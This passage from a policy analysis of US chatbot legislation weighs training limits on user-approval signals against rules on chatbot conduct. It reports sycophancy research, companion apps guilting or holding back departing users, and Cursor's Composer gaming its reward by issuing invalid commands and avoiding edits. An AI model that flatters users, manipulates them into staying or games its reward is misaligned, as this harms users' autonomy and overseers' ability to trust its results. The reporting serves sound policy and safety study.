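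Massey's bill restricted what developers could train a model to do, whatever data they used. A company that trained a chatbot to comfort grieving people would have committed a felony even if professional counselors had written every training example. A company that trained on users' heart reactions would have been harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor would have had to prove that it knowingly trained the model to form relationships. Meta's researchers, for example, knew that heart reactions were concentrated in moments of emotional bonding, but they were training the model to earn hearts, and bonding was one way to earn them.

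The proposal applied the argument about weights by making the training itself the offense, whether or not the model ever gave a harmful reply. It also showed how much a ban on a broad training objective can cover. An article in the National Law Review accepted that some targets were uncontroversial, such as training AI to encourage suicide or homicide, but objected that the bill would criminalize mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot, including simulating a human being in "appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". Emotional support is a poor proxy for manipulation, since a chatbot that tells a grieving widower to call his sister is providing support and may be making him less dependent on the chatbot.

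Both chambers of Tennessee's legislature passed SB 1493 on April 23, 2026, and it became law on May 22 as Public Chapter 1066, according to FastDemocracy (2026). The official description of the enacted law does not mention the felony provisions. It covers only a requirement that a state advisory commission study artificial intelligence and report by January 31, 2027. Anyone who cites SB 1493 as a law against training AI companions is almost certainly describing the bill as introduced.

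### Other states

Michigan's SB 760 has passed one chamber. The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker lists the bill as containing both training restrictions, which it defines as rules on training data, and limits on engagement optimization, which it defines as rules on encouraging users to stay. These two listings do not necessarily mean that the bill bans training with engagement signals.

In October 2026, Virginia lawmakers approved priorities for regulating chatbots that focus on child safety, parental controls and mental health risks (Thompson, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*). Gluck and Fryc's late August 2026 list of bills that had passed at least one legislative chamber included none from Virginia or Vermont. The tracker counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in August, and the Future of Privacy Forum later raised the count to nearly 126 in 37 states.

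### Why limits on data fall short of the argument

The table shows how three of the proposals would apply to particular practices. It uses the Senate bill as amended by Markey's substitute and the Tennessee bill as introduced.

| Practice | Youth AI Privacy Act | People-First Chatbot Bill | Tennessee SB 1493 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the chats of a user known to be 15 | Banned | Banned | Allowed, unless the aim is a prohibited behavior |
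| Training on an adult's chats | Allowed | Allowed with consent | Allowed, unless the aim is a prohibited behavior |
| Using a known 15-year-old's chats to correct an identified harm | Allowed | Allowed, but may need a parent's consent | Allowed, unless the aim is a prohibited behavior |
| Training an emotional companion on examples from paid writers | Allowed | Allowed, but risky features must be off for minors | A felony |

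The first two rows show a problem with limiting data as a remedy for flattery. A company usually trains one model for many users, so the model also affects people whose data it wasn't trained on. A 15-year-old whose data never enter training may still talk to a model that learned to flatter from adults' data. An adult who refuses consent receives the same model as one who agrees. Refusing protects her privacy by keeping her messages out of training, but the model can still flatter her because of what it learned from other users.

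Consent requirements would also have to cut the supply of signals drastically to change the model. Meta's heart predictor used only about 100,000 responses with hearts. A service that sends 100 million messages a day would collect that many hearts daily at Meta's rate of one per thousand messages. If only one user in twenty consented to training, and those users were typical, the service would still collect 100,000 usable hearts in 20 days. However, consenting users may well not be typical. If the people most attached to the chatbot are also the most willing to share their data, a consent rule could make the remaining signals less representative and more favorable to attachment.

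Besides protecting privacy, limits on minors' data would prevent a company from training directly on what keeps known teenagers talking, which may differ from what keeps adults talking. This protection would be strongest on a service mainly for teenagers, where the limits would remove most of the available signals, and much weaker on a general-purpose chatbot, where adults supply plenty of ratings.

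A rule that matched the argument for prohibition would have to name the signals and apply to every user. The training clauses in the Senate bill and the model bill mention neither thumbs-up ratings nor retention. A legislator could extend the model bill's definition of training to cover any record of a user's approval or use, ban such training for adults as well as minors, and keep the exceptions for finding and correcting harm. The company would no longer need to know a user's age or obtain her consent, because the ban would apply to everyone. The rule would also prevent more useful training than a privacy rule would. If a user pressed thumbs-down because a spreadsheet formula didn't work, the developer could not use that rating to train a better model unless a broken formula counted as a harm.

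## The case for regulating what chatbots do

A conduct rule would let the developer learn from the broken spreadsheet formula. A company could train on any user signal, as long as the finished chatbot did not flatter people, plead with them to stay, or do anything else the rule prohibited. California adopted this approach for children in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Over the previous 18 months, legislators had written and abandoned several clauses that would have tied a chatbot's conduct to engagement.

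### Why regulate replies rather than training

Anyone with an account can see what a chatbot says. A parent can read a transcript, and a state investigator can compare a chatbot's replies to the same thousand messages before and after an update. But finding out which signals went into a reward model would require records that only the company holds.

A conduct rule also works when the cause of a problem is unclear, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update. If the law banned training with ratings, lawyers would have to argue about whether memory, fresher data or the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was responsible. A ban on excessive flattery would instead require them to argue about whether the model flattered people and what OpenAI had done to prevent it. That ban would also apply if OpenAI had trained the model flawlessly but then chosen the most flattering of several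 candidates, or made the model more flattering with a new system prompt.

Training methods also change faster than statutes. A law that barred thumbs-up ratings from reward models might not cover a company that used a second model to guess how pleased a user was from the wording of her messages. Legislators would have to keep amending the law to cover new techniques. A rule against telling a child that her ordinary poem is a masterpiece would apply however the chatbot was trained.

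Supporters of training restrictions reply that some changes are too slight to see in any one answer. But a regulator could give both versions of a model a few hundred flawed business plans, and would easily notice if the share of candid answers fell from 80% to 60%. Deciding what share is acceptable is harder, and California's law doesn't set one.

Conduct rules can still influence training, because a company has to fix the behavior somehow. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which they described as dark patterns, or designs that impair people's autonomy. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the attorneys general urged companies to test for such outputs before release and to recall products they couldn't fix. They also asked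 companies to require instruction on sycophancy for the people whose feedback trains the models. A company under such pressure might well stop rewarding models for thumbs-up ratings, but it could choose another remedy if that worked better.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Research on companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, shows how much outsiders can learn from a chatbot's conduct alone. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. More than a third of the time, the chatbot replied with a tactic that could delay the user's departure. It made the user feel guilty, protested that she was leaving too soon, hinted at something she would miss, or described its character physically holding her back.

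The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A company that measured only session length would therefore have counted the tactics as a success while they were driving users away.

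The study does not show why the apps behaved this way. Their developers may have written the tactics into system prompts, or the models may have learned them from user signals or from romantic fiction. A regulator would have to find out which in order to enforce a training restriction, but could start enforcing a conduct rule with the 1,200 goodbyes in the study.

### How SB 243 lost its engagement clause

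California's first companion-chatbot law, State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, began as a bill with a broad rule on engagement. The rule applied to operators, the people or companies that make companion chatbots available to users in the state, and it protected adults as well as children. The March 2025 version, as summarized in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

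The clause did not mention training but might still have covered it. A company that rewarded its model for long sessions would have struggled to argue that it was taking reasonable steps to stop the model from encouraging them.

The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the clause. It argued that other digital products had long used variable rewards to increase engagement, often at the expense of users' mental health. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed the clause as a restriction on speech. EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify the government "preventing all users, especially adults, from experiencing chatbots in this way".

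The engagement clause was still in the bill in July. By then, committee staff were citing OpenAI's April update and attributing sycophancy to reinforcement learning that favors pleasant short-term interactions over users' long-term well-being, but they recommended a rule on chatbots' conduct. They explained in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) that the clause would cover unsolicited messages such as "I miss you". A letter from trade groups, quoted in the same analysis, objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, the cost of outside audits, and users' right to sue, but not to the engagement clause.

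Amendments dated September 4, 2025 removed the engagement clause. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) lists other changes made then, including fewer reminders that the chatbot is artificial, company reports in place of independent audits, and exemptions for smart speakers and video games. It acknowledges that the bill lost some support because of the amendments, but does not mention the clause's removal or who wanted it removed.

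The bill's former supporters also said little about the clause. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, withdrew its support in a letter with four main complaints, none of which concerned engagement. California's pediatricians also withdrew their support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). The Computer and Communications Industry Association switched from opposition to support, telling CalMatters (2025) that the amended bill would make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products". The association evidently liked the amended bill as a whole, but that does not show that it asked for the clause to be deleted. Of the recorded objections, EFF's best matches the deletion, though EFF had made it five months earlier.

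Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on October 13, 2025. As enacted, the bill defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as many video-game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT is not on the list of exclusions, and committee staff had argued that the bill should cover general-purpose chatbots because people form intense attachments to them too. The closest the final text comes to an engagement rule is a requirement that operators remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

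### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported a stricter bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. The April 2025 version of the bill would have created a board to classify AI products by their risk to children. It placed companionship chatbots likely to create an ongoing emotional attachment in the prohibited category.

The version of the bill that reached Newsom did not need a board to decide this. It banned offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably do certain things, such as encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexually explicit interactions. It also covered chatbots that optimized engagement at the expense of safety.

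Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". His concern is understandable, because a language model can produce an enormous range of replies and a determined user can often get a bad one out of it. If a company had to prevent every foreseeable bad reply, its safest course would be to exclude minors altogether. The passages of the veto message that the committee quotes are about the bill's breadth and do not single out engagement.

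The 2026 law avoids this problem with a weaker standard. An operator must take "reasonable measures to prevent" the listed behaviors, so a single bad reply is not automatically a violation.

### From sycophancy to excessive praise

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child-safety and civil-society groups criticized its contents and the idea of bypassing the legislature, and the sponsors halted the effort. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan.

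Both bills referred to engagement again. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the April version defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning those sycophantic enough that they would likely substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The drafters took this impairment test from the definition of a dark pattern in California's consumer privacy law. SB 1119 still contained the same definitions on June 25.

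This definition would have made user signals important evidence. A prosecutor could have cited a reward based on return visits, or a memo recommending a model because it lengthened sessions, to show that a chatbot validated children for the purpose of optimizing engagement. The company's A/B tests could have shown the effect. But the prosecutor would have needed to obtain those records, so the definition lost much of the practical advantage of a conduct rule. It also did not explain how to tell whether engagement was the primary effect of a compliment or a secondary one.

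Industry groups criticized the definition. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and the test subjective, and asked legislators to prohibit "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the clause was too vague to comply with and might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff suggested that Padilla clarify the definition.

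The final text drops the definition and any mention of engagement. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. This change resembles what the Chamber's coalition had requested and came within two months of the request. The bill's authors haven't publicly attributed it to the coalition. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Wicks refers only to months of negotiation with stakeholders.

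Children's advocates got part of what they wanted from the same revision. A teachers' union had asked for a ban on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Two other groups wanted California to borrow from a New York bill that built on AB 1064, and committee staff suggested that Padilla consider it. The enacted list includes several items missing from the committee's summary of the June version, such as expressing romantic interest in a child and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It does not include a general ban on simulated friendship.

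The new flattery clause is easier to apply than the old definition. If a 13-year-old shares a competent poem and the chatbot compares her to Emily Dickinson, a judge can find the praise disproportionate without seeing any company data. People will still disagree about borderline cases, since encouragement that would embarrass an adult may suit a nervous child.

The clause is also narrower, because sycophancy includes agreement as well as praise. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot that he wants to drop all his friends over a minor slight, and it replies that this sounds like the right decision. Although the reply contains no flattery, it might have counted as validating his desires under the June definition, if engagement was the purpose or effect. Under the enacted law, a prosecutor would have to fit the reply into another item on the list, and it is not clear that any would apply. The June definition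 referred to preferences and desires but not to beliefs, so it might not have covered agreement with a teenager's delusion.

The table compares the successive texts.

| Text | What it targeted | Users protected | Main evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, March to July 2025 | Unpredictable rewards and encouraging more engagement | Everyone | Chats, and the operator's preventive steps |
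| SB 243, enacted October 2025 | No engagement rule, only break reminders | Known minors | A missing reminder |
| AB 1064, vetoed October 2025 | Listed harmful behaviors, and engagement placed above safety | Minors | What the chatbot was foreseeably capable of |
| SB 1119, June 2026 | Validation to optimize engagement, if it impaired autonomy | Children | Chats, and company records on purpose or effect |
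| SB 1119, enacted September 2026 | Disproportionate praise or flattery | Children | Chats in context, and the operator's preventive measures |

### What Adam's Law requires

SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the inactive file on August 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026), which left SB 1119 as the surviving bill. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

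The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a child as anyone under 18. An operator must either determine users' ages by the methods the law specifies or give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that admits children must set its chatbot, by default, to:

- keep persistent memory off, so that it does not draw on a child's earlier conversations;
- send no push notifications;
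- end any continuous session after one hour;
- limit the child's total chatting time, across all the operator's companion chatbots, to two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, and only from an account linked to the child's. The memory rule has exceptions for safety, identification and user preferences. It is also looser for users aged 16 and 17, who may reopen stored conversations if the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

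These defaults limit what a company can gain from a child's attachment, whatever signals it uses to train its models. Once a child has used her two hours, a more captivating model cannot keep her longer that day unless a parent has raised the limit. It could still bring her back every afternoon, so the limit restrains session length more than it restrains return visits.

The time limits are also broad. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the definition of a companion chatbot includes general-purpose assistants, so rules written for artificial friends would also apply to a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork. That is a reasonable objection to the default limits, although a parent with a linked account can change them.

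The law lists 14 kinds of conduct that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some concern immediate dangers, such as encouraging self-harm or taking part in sexual material. Several others bear on attachment and engagement. With a child, the chatbot should not:

- discourage her from taking breaks, or suggest that she needs to return frequently;
- claim to be sentient, human or capable of emotion;
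- claim to understand her because of a special relationship;
- encourage her to rely on it for emotional support;
- ask for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping up the relationship;
- urge her to get around parental controls or hide how much she uses it.

This list would cover many of the goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' study if they were addressed to a child. A chatbot that protested at being left would probably be discouraging a break, and one that said it was heartbroken would be claiming emotion. A teasing hint that the chatbot had one more thing to tell the child is harder to classify, because it contains no flattery or claim of feeling and does not openly discourage her from leaving. SB 243's original language on encouraging increased engagement would have fitted the hint better.

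That original language would also have protected adults like those in the study's experiments. Adam's Law protects them only if an operator treats all its users as children. The group Oakland Privacy unsuccessfully asked the legislature to extend the bill to users of every age.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take measures that reasonably mitigate them. An update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 would probably qualify as a substantial modification, since the law counts any update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance. However, the assessment concerns "covered harms", which include psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable. An operator might conclude that ordinary flattery doesn't meet this threshold and leave it out. The operator would still have to take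 reasonable measures against disproportionate praise, and would have difficulty showing that they were reasonable without having tested them.

Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. Independent audits follow later, and both public prosecutors and harmed families can sue.

The final version of Adam's Law also deletes the section of SB 243 that applies to known minors, which requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind minors to take breaks, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. TechNet had complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of duties toward minors, such as break reminders every three hours under one law and "periodic" notices under the other, and committee staff had suggested that Padilla align the two. The bill keeps SB 243's suicide-prevention protocol and its notice for anyone who might mistake the chatbot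 for a person.

Read alone, SB 1119 appears to remove the old duties toward known minors six months before the replacements begin. The bill sets no start date for removing them, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them. Another of Padilla's bills on companion chatbots, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), could affect this result if enacted.

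Chatbot bills elsewhere also regulate conduct. The engagement practices in these bills, as the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker describes them, are closer to California's list of barred conduct than to the June definition of sycophancy.

### Whether the data limit reaches training

Adam's Law contains one provision that may restrict training itself, although it does not mention training. From July 2027, an operator may use or share a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot only as needed to provide or maintain a product or service that the child requested, to protect safety, security or the integrity of the service, or to meet legal obligations and defend legal claims.

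Read in its ordinary sense, the provision covers a good deal of training. Adjusting a model on a girl's conversations uses her information, and it is hard to call this necessary for answering her questions. OpenAI and Anthropic already serve customers whose conversations they do not train on by default, so they evidently can provide a chatbot without such training. Google describes its training on users' chats as a way to improve its services, but the provision does not list that purpose.

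An operator's best reply would rely on the word "maintain". The operator could argue that some training is necessary to keep the service working as well as before, because language changes, users find new ways to break safeguards, and a model that never learned from recent conversations might get worse. This argument is plausible for repairing a fault that children have encountered. It is much weaker for a reward built from their thumbs-up ratings or return visits, because a chatbot can work well without one.

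The drafting history doesn't settle whether the bill bars training on children's conversations. The June version prohibited every use of a child's information that it did not expressly authorize. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition pointed out that it authorized none, which made the clause a blanket ban. The final text addresses that complaint by listing permitted purposes. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, had asked for an explicit ban on training with children's conversations, but the legislature did not add one. A company could argue that lawmakers considered the idea and rejected it, and a prosecutor could answer that the bill's general wording already covered it.

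The safety purpose, at least, clearly allows training that corrects harmful behavior, much like the safety exceptions in the federal Youth AI Privacy Act.

The California provision may cover engagement signals more fully than parts of the federal bill do. It applies to information "gathered through" the chatbot, which seems to include session length and return visits as well as what a child types. But it borrows its definition of personal information from the state's general privacy law, which excludes data a company has properly de-identified. An operator that removed anything linking children's ratings to a person could argue that it was free to train on those ratings.

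An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the data limit to all of them, which would also protect adults' information. An operator that does determine ages may train on adults' ratings and session lengths and offer the resulting model to children. The law would then depend on its conduct rules to address whatever the model had learned from that data.

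## The case for keeping user signals and correcting their faults

California's new law lets companies that check their users' ages keep training on adults' ratings and session lengths. Developers who train on user signals, and some researchers, would defend allowing this. They accept that the signals can make a model flattering, but they would keep the signals and measure and correct that fault, because they think no other source gives developers as much information about what happens after the model answers.

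### What users notice

A paid rater judges a spreadsheet formula by reading it, while the user pastes it into her spreadsheet and gets an error. She also knows things she left out of her request, such as her software version and what her manager will accept. When she presses thumbs-down, something has usually gone wrong, and she may be the only person who can know it.

Paid annotation has other limits. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) from Meta and Johns Hopkins University point out that annotators judge isolated requests that are not their own. The number of judgments also depends on the developer's budget, while the number of user reactions grows with use.

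Another argument for keeping user signals is that a developer that ignores its users' feedback has to rely on the taste of its own staff and contractors. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and conceded that a single default personality could not capture every preference among them. The update it withdrew that month fits this argument poorly, because the doubts of a few expert testers proved sounder than the approval of the users in the A/B test.

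Ratings are only a small part of what users reveal, because people often explain in their next message what was wrong. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request and included some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of users' messages. Many of these ask for more detail rather than report an error, but a developer that learned from them would still get far more correction than praise.

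### What models have learned from real conversations

Jin and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, use these follow-up messages to rewrite its unsatisfactory answers, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. Another model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones by simulating how each user would rate them. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52% afterward.

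Most of that gain came without the users' comments. In a control version, Llama wrote new answers without access to its first attempt or the user's comment, and training on these raised its win rate to 46.3%. The comments and first attempts together therefore account for roughly 6 of the 20 points.

The researchers also had to clean the feedback, using reward models to discard poor rewrites and low-quality examples. Without this filter, the gain shrank to about a tenth of its size. This supports the view that developers should correct user signals rather than use them raw. However, filtering also passes the reward models' preferences into the trained model.

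Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user complains that she wanted only the one word. The method shows the model the original question again with the complaint attached, and recalculates how likely it would be to produce each token (a word or part of a word) of its first answer. Each token gets the score

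A = log [ P(token | conversation, follow-up) / P(token | conversation) ].

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. When the follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, the scores are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations, with mostly modest gains. One model with 8 billion parameters rose from 83.9% to 85% on a test of following instructions, and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness. These conversations came from a collection already filtered for signs of feedback. On a random sample of conversations, the gains were smaller, and the model got slightly worse at hard math and coding problems.

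The method's weakness is that it moves the model toward whatever the user asks for. Suppose the would-be café owner responds to a candid answer with "Why are you so negative? I need support." The model would become more supportive and less candid, even though her message was a correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their method optimizes the model for the hidden preferences of the user it is talking to. They warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

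Whether a user's reaction is informative depends on what the user can see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained very small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In one setting, a shopper knew whether the model had bought the right product. In another, a customer saw only the conversation, not the database that the model was supposed to update. A separate model classified these customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had expressed thanks.

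The customers in Kongsilp's study were simulated and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the 80% figure probably won't carry over to ChatGPT. But the reason behind the figure, that a reaction cannot contain information the user lacks, applies more widely. The case for user signals is therefore strongest where people can quickly see whether an answer worked, as programmers usually can.

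### Training on accepted code

Cursor, a code editor built around language models, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model behind Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, on these choices.

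In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the programmer accepts it, is above 25%, so training teaches the model to withhold suggestions with a lower chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw about a fifth fewer. In this case, a reward based on approval made the product less intrusive.

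Acceptance rates can also mislead a model's developer. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimized its Copilot coding assistant for acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub kept the signal but added others, including how many accepted characters remained in the programmer's code. GitHub reports that its next model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%.

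Cursor now applies a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that the company could use people's reactions to produce a new version as often as every five hours. The company reported small improvements in an A/B test, with the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rising by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%.

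Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done are less forgiving. This is plausible for code, but less so for flattery, because a flattered user has no failed task to complain about.

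### Why approval is hard to ban separately

Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is an explicit approval signal, so a ban on training with any record of users' approval or use would stop Cursor from using it. The ban would probably also cover GitHub's training on data from its individual customers. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on these customers' interactions unless they opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026*. GitHub lists thumbs ratings and the outputs that users accept or modify among the data it may collect.

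If a law banned training on approval but allowed training on correction, the company in Cursor's example would have to drop the 0.75 reward for accepted suggestions but could keep the 0.25 penalty for rejected ones. The expected reward for showing a suggestion would then be −0.25(1 − p), where p is the chance that the user accepts it. This is never above zero, so the model would do best by never suggesting anything. The penalty is useful only when the company can weigh it against evidence that people wanted the suggestion.

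A ban limited to companion apps would avoid this problem for code editors, but not for general-purpose assistants. The same user may ask ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and, two messages later, whether she should quit her job. A rule could instead allow training on reactions to answers whose results the user could see. This would match Kongsilp's findings, but someone would have to sort enormous numbers of conversations, and many answers would not fit clearly into either category. Defenders of user signals can reasonably argue that developers are better placed than legislators to make such distinctions, but their case still depends on corrections that work.

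### Possible corrections and their weak points

The easiest correction is to give the signal less weight. In the café example, the flattering answer won once approval had a weight above about 0.24, but that threshold depends on how far the candid answer leads on the other rewards. If a question about a family quarrel has no clear answer, the candid reply might lead by only 0.03, compared with 0.17 in the café example. With the same gap in approval, the flattering answer would then win at a weight above about 0.04. A weight that is harmless for questions about spreadsheets could therefore favor flattery on personal questions, where it is also hardest to detect. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, even a weight of 0.1 lowered measured helpfulness.

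A developer could instead train a model only on negative feedback, on the theory that complaints are more informative than praise. But people also give a thumbs-down to candid advice they dislike, and a model can avoid complaints by agreeing with everyone or by doing less. At one point Cursor's model Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A chatbot might respond to a similar incentive with vague answers, which would be harder to notice.

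Another proposal is to ask users later whether the advice helped. GitHub automates this idea by counting retained characters, so code that a programmer accepts and then deletes does not count as a success. Personal advice is harder to follow up. Many users would ignore a question sent three months later, and those who answered would not know what would have happened if they had taken different advice.

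Flattery could also distort the answers to delayed questions. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in March 2026. In that study, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Someone who cut off her brother after such a conversation might later sincerely report that the advice had been excellent.

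Expert raters can recognize harm that users miss. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists and pediatricians, to write criteria for evaluating long and complex conversations. It described the criteria as a tool for evaluation and did not say whether it also used them as a reward. A company can apply such criteria to far more conversations than the physicians could read. However, doctors know only what the user has typed, and they have no special authority on questions outside medicine, such as whether to open a café. Paid raters also have their own biases.

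A sycophancy test that can block a launch doesn't depend on finding the cause of the problem. With such a test, OpenAI could have trained its April 2025 update exactly as it did and still have stopped it before release. But the test has to resemble the conversations in which the flattery appears, and OpenAI warned that its evaluations won't catch everything. The company also chooses the passing score, and does so when it already has a finished model and favorable A/B results.

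The last common proposal is to leave out emotional conversations or the data of vulnerable users. This would remove many of the ratings most likely to reward attachment, since Meta found that hearts clustered in moments of emotional bonding. But the company would have to infer sensitive facts about users to identify the vulnerable ones, and it would miss emotional conversations that look practical, such as one about a business plan. As with limits on minors' data, the excluded users would still talk to a model shaped by everyone else's reactions. Without an exception for safety, the company would also lose the conversations that could best reveal harm.

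Kleine Buening and colleagues also mention the possibility of giving the model principles for interpreting users' feedback, though they did not test it. A developer might tell the model to act on complaints about errors but not on requests for flattery. Kongsilp found that small models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse, which is some reason for caution about letting the model being trained decide which feedback to act on.

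None of these corrections removes the incentive to flatter in every kind of conversation. Some work well together, because a launch test can catch flattery that remains when user signals have a low weight. The evidence from coding suggests that developers find and fix faults in their signals, at least when the faults show up in something they already measure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

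In April 2025, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The promise concerns training but doesn't exclude any signal, and the public evidence that OpenAI kept it is a brief statement from the company about three months later. That December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to developers asking for much more. They wanted companies that detected sycophantic outputs to publicize the specific changes they made to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations.

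In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This is a product goal, and the company did not promise to keep session length or return visits out of training. It also argued that restraint makes commercial sense because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe long term. They probably will, but people who have become dependent on it may too.

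On the day of its August statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said that ChatGPT would soon help people think through high-stakes personal decisions rather than decide for them. Users can verify these changes, but not how much time spent matters inside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the New York Times investigation as showing that OpenAI optimized the chatbot to boost interaction. The Times's details about the April update support the narrower claim that return visits helped decide which model OpenAI launched. That decision came before the August statement, so it does not show that OpenAI broke its word.

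OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, bears more directly on training than the statement on time spent. OpenAI says the factors it considers when choosing rewards include adherence to the Spec and whether users like the answers. It can therefore commit to the Spec and still reward approval, and the balance between the two depends on weights it doesn't publish. The best evidence of compliance is the fall in sycophancy that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, which it measured itself.

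Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It says Claude should not flatter people or optimize for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it can affect the model's weights as well as its instructions. But the document describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, not the signals the company will leave out of training. Anthropic still reserves the right to train on conversations that users rate. Outsiders can test whether Claude flatters people, but they can't tell from its replies what Anthropic rewarded.

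### Industry objections in California

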